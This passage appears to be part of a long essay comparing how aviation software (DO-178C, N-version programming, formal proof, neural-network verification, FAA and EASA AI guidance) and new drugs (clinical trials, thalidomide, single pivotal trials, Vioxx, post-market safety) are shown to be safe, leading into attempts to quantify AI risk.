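Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A program that barely met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the improvement seen as bugs are removed. One experimental program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about another 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first and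 the rarest appear last.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a run of tests without failures. For someone with no earlier knowledge of the program, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Judged on that record alone, software that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An observer would need strong evidence from another source to be more confident.

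A good development process gives only limited assurance that new software will be ultra-reliable. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software in n projects out of n, and nothing else is known about it, one estimate of the probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes, the next project still has a 1-in-22 chance of falling short. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that all the projects were alike and that somebody could confirm that the first twenty had succeeded.

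Faster computers have weakened the argument that testing would take too long. A thousand processors, each running at a thousand times real speed, could simulate 3 billion hours of flight in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that computers can now run far more simulated tests than in 1993, but they point out that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each output is correct. A simulator would have missed the A330's fault unless somebody had thought to include that pattern of false readings.

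Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate ultra-high reliability in 1.3 years for software that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs per second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can calculate a software failure rate in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

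Some experts concluded from these limits that DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, had been right to allow certification of software without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this use of their work. They thought that if a calculation gives little ground for confidence before an aircraft enters service, the public ought to know. They suggested treating careful development as evidence about the chance that a program has no relevant faults, since reviews and tests are meant to remove faults rather than make them rarer.

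As that suggestion shows, a software failure rate would hide the fact that all aircraft running a program share its faults. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a program contains a fatal fault, and that the fault would cause a crash once in a million hours. The average is then one crash per billion hours, but no actual fleet would crash at that rate. Most likely the fault doesn't exist and the software never causes a crash. If it does exist, a fleet flying 3 million hours a year loses three aircraft annually until somebody finds the cause.

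### Independently written programs

Redundancy makes very low failure rates possible for hardware, and engineers have tried it with software too. Several teams write a program from the same requirements, the aircraft runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each run once per second and fail independently once in a million runs, Butler and Finelli put the chance that two fail together at about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

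Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system, working separately from the same requirements. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

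Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program.

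Programmers working separately had found the same parts of the problem hard. When deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The requirements did not cause this mistake. Using programmers from two universities didn't help either, because all the common faults the researchers had analysed at that stage appeared at both.

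Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other software. Some advocates of voting criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misdescribing it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* found a milder problem in twenty other programs. Fewer than 12% of their 61 faults were correlated, and most of the common ones were trivial enough for proper testing to catch.

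Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 requirements to agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, but with independent failures the average would have been below one.

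Separately written versions of a program are therefore worth having, but nobody can multiply their failure rates together. As with hardware channels, testing can't establish independence at the level aircraft need. Butler and Finelli point out that two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of running. Airbus made more modest use of two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310. If the programs disagree by too much, the system disconnects and the crew falls back on other procedures. This catches errors that make the programs disagree, but not an error that both make in the same way.

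### The failure rate beside level A

Summaries of DO-178C often list a failure rate next to each level, with one in a billion per hour beside level A. Lohn includes such a table, though he quotes the standard's warning against treating software like hardware. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, also has a failure-rate column. These rates are the FAA's guidelines for failure conditions of aircraft systems. When a failure condition is catastrophic, the one-in-a-billion guideline applies to the system and level A applies to its software, but meeting the objectives for level A doesn't show that the software achieves that rate.

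*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) uses aviation as a model in proposing that AI systems be certified against a numerical failure limit. Levy and Perl write that DO-178's assurances derive from system requirements, give one failure in a billion hours as the requirement for flight control, and conclude that verifiable numerical limits are possible for highly complex systems. That requirement does exist in aviation, but it is never verified for software. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that it came with the words "excluding software faults". A regulator that required a calculated rate of one failure in a billion hours for an AI program would be asking for something no maker of flight-control software has ever had to provide.

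Levy and Perl make a stronger case from the accident record. They report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Airliners have flown well over a billion hours since DO-178B appeared in 1992, so the rule of three would put the average rate of such crashes below about three per billion hours, although some of those aircraft carried older software. This is strong statistical evidence about the average of past designs, but it does not apply to any new program. It also leaves out accidents like those of the 737 MAX, in which software carried out a dangerous requirement.

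### Where formal proof is used

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use mathematical analysis to meet some objectives that they would otherwise meet through reviews or tests. The FAA accepts DO-333 only in combination with DO-178C, so a formal proof never replaces the whole process.

Airbus used proof before the supplement existed. For parts of the A380's most critical software, its engineers proved individual functions correct with a tool called Caveat instead of testing them. They wrote each function's detailed requirements as mathematical statements of what must be true before and after the function runs. They then used Caveat to help prove that, whenever the first statement held, the code made the second one true.

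The proof assumes that the rest of the program calls the function only under the stated conditions. It also covers only the source code, so engineers need separate evidence that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has not introduced an error. Airbus continued to test the assembled software on the aircraft's computers.

Another tool, Astrée, checked a much larger program for a narrower class of errors. In 2003 it proved that the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. The proof holds only if sensor readings stay within ranges that engineers supplied and the computer does arithmetic as specified. A program that always pushed the nose down could pass the same check, so passing it doesn't show that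 a program would fly the aircraft well.

Both proofs still apply only to a model. Structural engineers allow for differences between the model and reality by making a beam thicker than the calculation requires. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software has no obvious equivalent. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof should add to the rest of the evidence.

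### Why learned behaviour breaks the chain

A neural network computes its output by multiplying its inputs by numbers called weights, adding up the results, and repeating this through several layers. A training program, not a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. As Lohn observes, the designer of an ordinary automatic braking system decides in advance how it will respond to each reading, and reviewers can compare the code with those decisions, but the designer of a neural network makes no such explicit decisions.

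A developer could satisfy much of DO-178C for a neural network's code without learning anything about how the network behaves. The code consists mostly of short loops that multiply and add. In a common design, the only decision is whether a sum is positive. If it is, the program passes it on; otherwise, it passes on zero. Two tests fully exercise that decision, and they would do so even if the weights were random and the network useless.

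A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "warn the pilot if another aircraft is within 40 seconds". Reviewers can't expect an explanation in terms of flying for why a weight is 0.37 and not 0.36. For many tasks, the detailed requirements don't exist either. Nobody can define a runway in terms of the brightness of pixels, so developers train a network to recognise one. The training examples take the place of the missing requirements, and a code review won't reveal which kinds of runway they leave out.

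Lohn calculated that a system classifying ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make fewer than one error per 1,000 hours. In 2020, the best image classifiers chose the right label less than 90% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because image classifiers have improved since then and an aircraft can combine many images before acting. But successive images of the same runway look alike, so a network that misclassifies one will often misclassify the next.

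Regulators license pilots through examinations and supervised hours, without tracing their decisions to requirements, and one proposal is to license AI the same way. Lohn considers this promising in the long run, but points out that copies of a program are identical, unlike pilots. A flaw in a network is therefore a common cause of failure across the fleet, whereas one pilot's weakness affects only one aircraft at a time. However, this uniformity also allows much more testing of a network than any pilot could undergo.

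### What the regulators have proposed

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in flight. Regulators can examine the first kind as a fixed design, but evidence about the second goes out of date as the network changes. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses, gain experience and rely on industry standards where it can. It also advises against describing AI as though it were human, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate the system. The roadmap is a plan of work and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

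The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance on machine learning. The second edition, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. It leaves more autonomous systems for later and excludes networks that learn in service. Its main idea is "learning assurance", which extends the logic of DO-178C to data. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and keep separate data for the final test. They must then show that the trained network performs well on data it hasn't seen and behaves the same way after they transfer it to the aircraft's computer.

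This restores part of the chain, since an inspector can trace a requirement to the data that represent it and to the tests that check it. The training program still turns the data into weights, and the inspector has to judge the result by its performance. Showing that the data are representative also takes much judgement. A million runway images may include very few with low sun on wet concrete, and somebody has to realise that this combination matters.

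In November 2025 EASA proposed turning the approach into formal specifications, partly to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The public could comment until February 2026. The agency planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation, so the first one did not give manufacturers a complete route to approval.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324, that would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. The first edition focuses on networks that developers train before installation. It was still a draft in late 2025, more than six years after work began. That is slow by the AI industry's standards, but DO-178C took almost seven years even though it only updated an earlier standard.

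### A collision-avoidance network

Researchers have proved useful statements about at least one family of aircraft neural networks, those developed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in tables that took up about two gigabytes. To save memory on the aircraft, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables in less than three megabytes.

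Each network has 300 internal units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of neural networks in which each internal unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero. Once each unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving a unit's state open until it affects the answer and by ruling out large groups of combinations together.

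The team checked ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the team tried it. For another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, it succeeded on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. It also found inputs that violated two of the ten properties. Such a counterexample gives engineers a specific input on which the network fails, which millions of random tests could miss.

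The method quickly becomes slow as networks grow. One proof took about 50 hours for a single small network. Levy and Perl note that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Newer programs can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions, such as whether tiny changes to a particular image could alter its label.

Even a successful proof does not show that the drone avoids collisions. It covers one piece of advice at a time, but safety depends on a sequence of them and on how both aircraft move in between. It also assumes the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly and treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Real computers round their results, and a small rounding error can change which score is lowest.

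ACAS Xu was also an unusually favourable case. Its five inputs have clear physical meanings, so engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. The original tables supplied the intended advice in detail before anyone trained a network. Developers of a camera system that finds runways have no table of correct answers for every possible image, and they cannot write "a runway in fog" as a range of pixel values.

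## Drug approval and what clinical trials measure

The FDA asks companies to give a new drug to some patients and not to others, and to count what happens to both groups. Drug regulators don't ask for a specification of how a molecule should behave in every human body, because nobody can write one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. Of the three industries, medicine therefore relies most on counted outcomes, although companies design trials mainly to find out whether a drug works rather than how often it does harm.

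### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals, mainly to learn what it does and which doses are toxic. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first human trial, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, who take increasing doses while researchers measure how long the drug stays in the body and which side effects appear. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients with the disease take the drug so researchers can look for early signs of benefit and choose a dose. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and normally includes the pivotal trials, which the company designs to supply the main evidence for approval. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, and drugs fail most often in phase 2.

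After phase 3, the company submits its data, a proposed label and a description of how it will make the drug. FDA doctors and statisticians reanalyse the results themselves, and inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. A standard review takes about a year. The FDA approves the drug only for the uses and doses stated on the label.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

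Since 1938, American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. Congress imposed this requirement after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Until 1962, companies did not have to show that their drugs worked or get FDA approval. They could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period.

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged embryos, and more than 10,000 babies around the world were born with missing or shortened limbs or other injuries. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. She still hadn't cleared it in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to the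 injuries. The American company had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, which the law allowed, and at least 17 American babies were born with thalidomide injuries.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing for a drug law since 1959, mostly because of high prices and exaggerated advertising. He got the votes to pass one after the thalidomide disaster. From October 1962, a company needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug, and "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug did what the label claimed.

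The new requirement to prove effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and might well have met it. A stubborn reviewer had kept the drug off the American market by demanding better safety evidence under the old law. But the requirement improved safety indirectly, by sparing patients the risk of side effects from useless drugs and by making controlled trials routine.

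### How randomisation supports a causal claim

Patients often recover without treatment, or feel better because they expect to. People who choose to take a preventive medicine also tend to look after themselves in other ways. Someone who simply compared people who took a drug with people who didn't would attribute all of these effects to the drug.

In a randomised trial, a computer in effect tosses a coin for each patient. Suppose it assigns 1,000 heart patients to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. Chance spreads smokers, people with bad genes and people with undiscovered conditions roughly equally between the two groups. If 100 people die on the placebo and 70 on the drug, either the drug saved lives or the coin tosses favoured it. If the drug had no effect, a gap that large in its favour would appear in about 1% of such trials.

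The calculation doesn't depend on how the drug works. A risk assessment for a reactor is wrong if the analysts leave out an important accident sequence, but a drug that kills patients in a way nobody imagined still raises the number of deaths in the group that took it.

Predicting a drug's benefit from its mechanism can go badly wrong. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. Encainide and flecainide suppress irregular heartbeats, so doctors reasonably assumed the drugs saved lives and prescribed them widely. In a randomised trial that began in 1987, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

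The irregular heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement meant to predict whether patients will benefit. Surrogates are popular because measuring them is quicker than waiting for patients to die or recover. The FDA prefers direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive, but it accepts surrogates that research has validated. Under a faster route called accelerated approval, it also accepts surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

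A randomised trial can still become biased after patients are assigned to groups. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of a drug with effects so noticeable that patients can guess they are taking it. If the researchers measure how far patients walk in six minutes, those who guess they have the drug may try harder. Large numbers of dropouts can also bias the results, since the people who leave may be the ones the drug isn't helping.

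Some companies compare a new drug with an established one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. That result could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did, so it is weak evidence that the new drug works unless earlier trials consistently found a large benefit from the established drug.

### False positives, power and the second trial

The false-positive rate is the chance that a trial will appear to show a benefit from a useless drug. Companies commonly design trials so that this chance is 2.5%, or one in 40. If the FDA requires success in two independent trials, a useless drug has to be lucky twice:

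0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

or 1 in 1,600.

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect a benefit of a given size if the drug provides it. Power rises with the number of patients, and companies often aim for 90%. At that level, an effective drug passes two trials 81% of the time, so requiring a second trial nearly doubles the number of effective drugs that fail.

With a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the share of successful drugs that are useless can be higher or lower than 2.5%, because it also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. The table shows the results for 1,000 drugs in trials with 90% power.

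| Effective drugs among the 1,000 | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | About 23 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | About 13 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 | 0.1% |

In a field where most candidate drugs fail, requiring only one trial lets through a worrying number of useless drugs. Where half the candidates work, requiring a second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs but also rejects 45 good ones, unless their makers can afford to try again. FDA similarly says in the draft that the usual 2.5% level may be too lax for a single trial if scientists don't understand the disease or the drug well, and that it may ask for a stricter one.

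The figure of 1 in 1,600 applies only if the company ran exactly two trials. If it ran ten trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance of at least two successes would be about 1 in 41, nearly the same as the chance of success in a single trial. The agency therefore considers every relevant trial, and a well-run trial that finds no benefit can cast doubt on the successful ones.

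It also assumes that the trials are independent. Two identical trials can share a flaw, much as two backup generators can share a bad batch of fuel. The FDA therefore considers two trials with different designs potentially more persuasive than two identical ones. For example, a company might test a diabetes drug in one trial on patients who rely on diet and exercise, and in another on patients who already take two or three other medicines.

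A single trial can protect against luck as well as two can. With slightly less than twice the usual number of patients, it could use a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,600 and still have 90% power, compared with 81% for two ordinary trials together. The advantage of a second trial is that different doctors, patients and methods may expose a bias that adding patients to the first trial would not reveal.

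### One pivotal trial as the default

The 1962 law refers to "investigations" in the plural, and regulators generally took this to mean at least two. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and approval based on a single trial gradually became normal. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often relied on a single study, and said this raised concerns about the strength of the evidence.

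In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made one trial the official default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), they accept that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6. But they argue that this matters most when companies test substances at random, whereas researchers now usually know which molecule in the body a drug acts on and can check that the drug has the expected intermediate effects. A pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and can take years. Prasad and Makary would rather have reviewers examine one trial closely than spread their time over several.

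Their best point is that the number of trials is a poor measure of their quality. If a company compares its drug with an outdated treatment in both trials, the second success adds almost nothing. However, this is a reason to demand better trials, and two good trials are still stronger evidence than one of the same size.

The argument from mechanism is less secure. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved blood counts. The science behind it was sound, and the benefit was large enough to show up later in national death statistics. But doctors also thought they understood why encainide and flecainide would save lives. Prasad and Makary partly allow for such cases by saying that the FDA may still require more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear, or when a trial has a serious weakness or measures a short-term or surrogate outcome.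 Imatinib's blood counts were a surrogate outcome, so the FDA could have required another trial even in their model case.

The draft guidance that followed in June is more cautious than the announcement. It describes how one trial can be enough, but FDA generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. FDA also removed an earlier draft's passage about one large trial being equivalent to two, explaining in its notice of the change that a company relying on one trial must always supply confirmatory evidence as well.

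Relying on one trial also leaves no backup if something goes wrong, such as a refrigeration failure that spoils the drug. In an example from Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, each trial has a 4% chance of such a serious failure. The chance of losing two independent trials is 0.16%, so relying on one makes losing all usable pivotal data 25 times as likely.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In BioSpace's *It's Official*, the consultant Steven Grossman said the policy appeared to undermine the agency's commitment to patients, while analysts at the bank RBC expected "more evolution than revolution". European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally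 compelling, but in September their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". By December, Makary and Prasad had left their posts and the public comment period on the draft had closed. The 1997 law still allowed the agency to ask for one trial or two.

### Which harms the trials can miss

To approve a drug, the FDA must find it safe for its intended use as well as effective, and the agency has no equivalent of the 2.5% test for safety. Companies usually choose the size of a pivotal trial to detect the drug's benefit, and the same patients provide much of the safety evidence. According to The Hospitalist, the Yale researcher Joseph Ross and colleagues noted that most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

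FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) gives the usual patient numbers for drugs meant for long-term use. Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on this guideline, known as ICH E1. For each number, the table shows the zero-failure bound and the chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

| Length of treatment | People treated | Highest rate compatible with no cases | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm at least once |
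|---|---|---|---|
| Any | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 78% |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 26% to 45% |
| One year | 100 | 1 in 33 | 10% |

When the regulators chose these numbers, they expected companies to measure side effects that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but not those that affect fewer than one in 1,000. If a drug has a side effect that kills one in every 2,000 patients, there is nearly an even chance that none of 1,500 people who take it will die from it. If 10 million people then take the drug, it will kill about 5,000 of them. The antibiotic chloramphenicol causes bone-marrow failure in roughly one patient in 30,000, and a company would have to treat about 90,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that rare.

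An increase in a common illness is harder to detect than the table suggests, because some patients would get the illness without the drug. Suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%, or one extra heart attack for every 200 patients. Researchers would need about 10,400 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With 750 in each, they would detect it only about one time in seven.

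The guideline therefore calls for larger studies in some cases, for instance when animal tests or similar drugs suggest a delayed harm, when a drug might worsen an already common illness, or when its benefit is small. It allows smaller ones when few people have the disease. The move to one trial could reduce the safety evidence along with the evidence of benefit, and FDA warns in its draft that a trial sufficient to show effectiveness may be too small or too short to judge safety. If a company replaced two trials, each with 750 people taking the drug, with one such trial, the upper bound on the rate of an unseen harm would double from one in 500 to one in 250.

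### Whether side effects have a numerical limit

No single threshold for acceptable side effects applies to all drugs, although the Future of Life Institute's claim about drugs depends on one. A drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as labeled, and the FDA may accept greater risks when the benefit is larger or more certain.

The acceptable rate of serious side effects therefore differs greatly between drugs. In 1989 the FDA approved clozapine for severe schizophrenia that other medicines had failed to help, although it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells in nearly 1% of patients. Patients had to have regular blood tests. In 2000 the agency asked companies to stop selling phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient of cold remedies and diet pills, because of an estimated 200 to 500 strokes a year among millions of users. The strokes were far rarer than clozapine's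 side effect, but relieving a stuffy nose or suppressing appetite didn't justify even a small risk of stroke.

The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer. The drug is as dangerous to an embryo as it was in 1961, but strict rules on pregnancy tests and contraception now keep it away from embryos. These patients also have much more to gain than people who took it to help them sleep.

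Drug regulation does contain some narrower numerical limits. International guidelines restrict impurities that can damage DNA to an amount that should cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people treated for life. A fixed limit makes sense here because impurities have no benefit to weigh against the risk. From 2008 to 2020, the FDA also asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out, before approval, an 80% increase in heart attacks and similar events relative to other patients.

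Tegmark's version, which rules out only drugs with no quantitative bounds on side effects, is closer to the truth. Trials produce such bounds, and labels list how often the common side effects occurred. But the bound on an unseen harm depends on how many people took the drug, and the company doesn't have to bring it below any particular value. ICH E1, the source of the usual numbers, is a guideline rather than a law.

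### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller designed to avoid the stomach bleeding that older drugs caused. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after about 5,000 people had taken it in trials, well above the guideline's 1,500.

In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it. This was possible, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. ICH E1 had noted five years earlier that comparing two active drugs does not directly measure how often the harm would have happened anyway. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

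Merck ran a trial to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, giving about 2,600 people either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 person-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later combined relative risks from studies with figures on how many people took the drug, and estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

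The harm amounted to about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. That isn't rare, but the guideline asks companies to treat 100 people for that long. A group that size would have had one or two events instead of about one, which is too small a difference to notice.

### Monitoring, label changes and withdrawals

After approval, companies must send the FDA the reports of suspected side effects they receive, and doctors and patients can also report directly. These reports are good for detecting rare, striking harms, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person, but poor for detecting extra heart attacks among old people taking a painkiller, because few doctors suspect the drug. The reports can't give a reliable rate of side effects because nobody knows what share of cases doctors report or how many people took the drug without trouble.

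Partly in response to Vioxx, Congress passed a law in 2007 that allowed the FDA to require new studies and label changes after approval. The law also led to a system for searching the insurance and medical records of millions of patients. These records show how many people took a drug, but doctors chose who received it, so researchers lose the protection of randomisation. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has been shifting toward evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market.

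If a new danger appears, the FDA can warn doctors, restrict who may receive the drug or require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a label. Withdrawal is the last resort, and companies usually agree to it before the agency forces them.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) measured how often these things happen by tracking, until February 2017, the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications (PCOM Library, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). The events affected about a third of the products, some more than once. Downing told Pharmacy Times (*Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*) that the risks emerged four years after approval on average, which left many patients exposed in the meantime. He also said the number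 of discoveries suggested that the FDA was taking its job seriously.

The study counted regulators' actions rather than injured patients. A boxed warning may concern a serious danger to a few people or a modest one to many, and a drug that nobody monitors will never get one. Only 3 of the 222 products, about 1 in 74, proved dangerous enough to be withdrawn from the market. An older estimate cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* puts the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal at 20% over 25 years, with half of the new boxed warnings appearing within seven years.

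Safety problems appear more often in drugs that the FDA approved on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36. That is twice the share in Downing's study, but most of the actions were ordinary new warnings, which Downing didn't count. Only six of the drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. Downing's own comparison is fairer, and it also found more safety events after accelerated approval. Products the FDA approved close to its review deadline also had more events, while those it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer, so quick reviews aren't necessarily careless.

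### The cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA argue that it is too slow because the public notices the harm when it approves a dangerous drug but not when it delays a good one. The victims of Vioxx could be identified, and they hired lawyers. If the agency delays a good drug by two years, the people who die in that time usually don't know that it could have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably improving their quality. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in countries without such a law.

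AIDS patients made the same case in the 1980s, when they had no effective treatment and little time. Their protests helped bring about accelerated approval in 1992. The FDA now accepts the principle, and describes its flexibility with fatal or untreatable diseases as a balance between uncertainty and the risk of "rejecting or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy". It also admits to some avoidable delay in the early stages. In June 2026, it reported that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than they needed for a first human trial, and estimated that clearer instructions could save them 6 to 12 months (FDA, 2026).

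Requiring a second trial can delay a drug that would save many lives. Suppose a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year if it works, it has passed one trial, and another would take two years. In a field where half of all candidates work, the drug is about 97% likely to be effective, so waiting would lead to about 9,700 preventable deaths in expectation. Waiting would also avoid a 3% chance of approving a useless drug, which has side effects and may keep patients from treatments that work. For a fatal disease with no other treatment, that chance would rarely justify the wait.

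The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for Vioxx. Patients could already take older painkillers, which relieved pain about as well but could cause serious stomach bleeding. Waiting for a long placebo-controlled trial would have led to bleeding ulcers in some patients, but if Graham's estimate is even roughly right, it would have spared many more people a heart attack or stroke.

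## Attempts to calculate a risk figure for AI

Lawmakers already ask AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but they leave the method open. The code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage but gives no figure for likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

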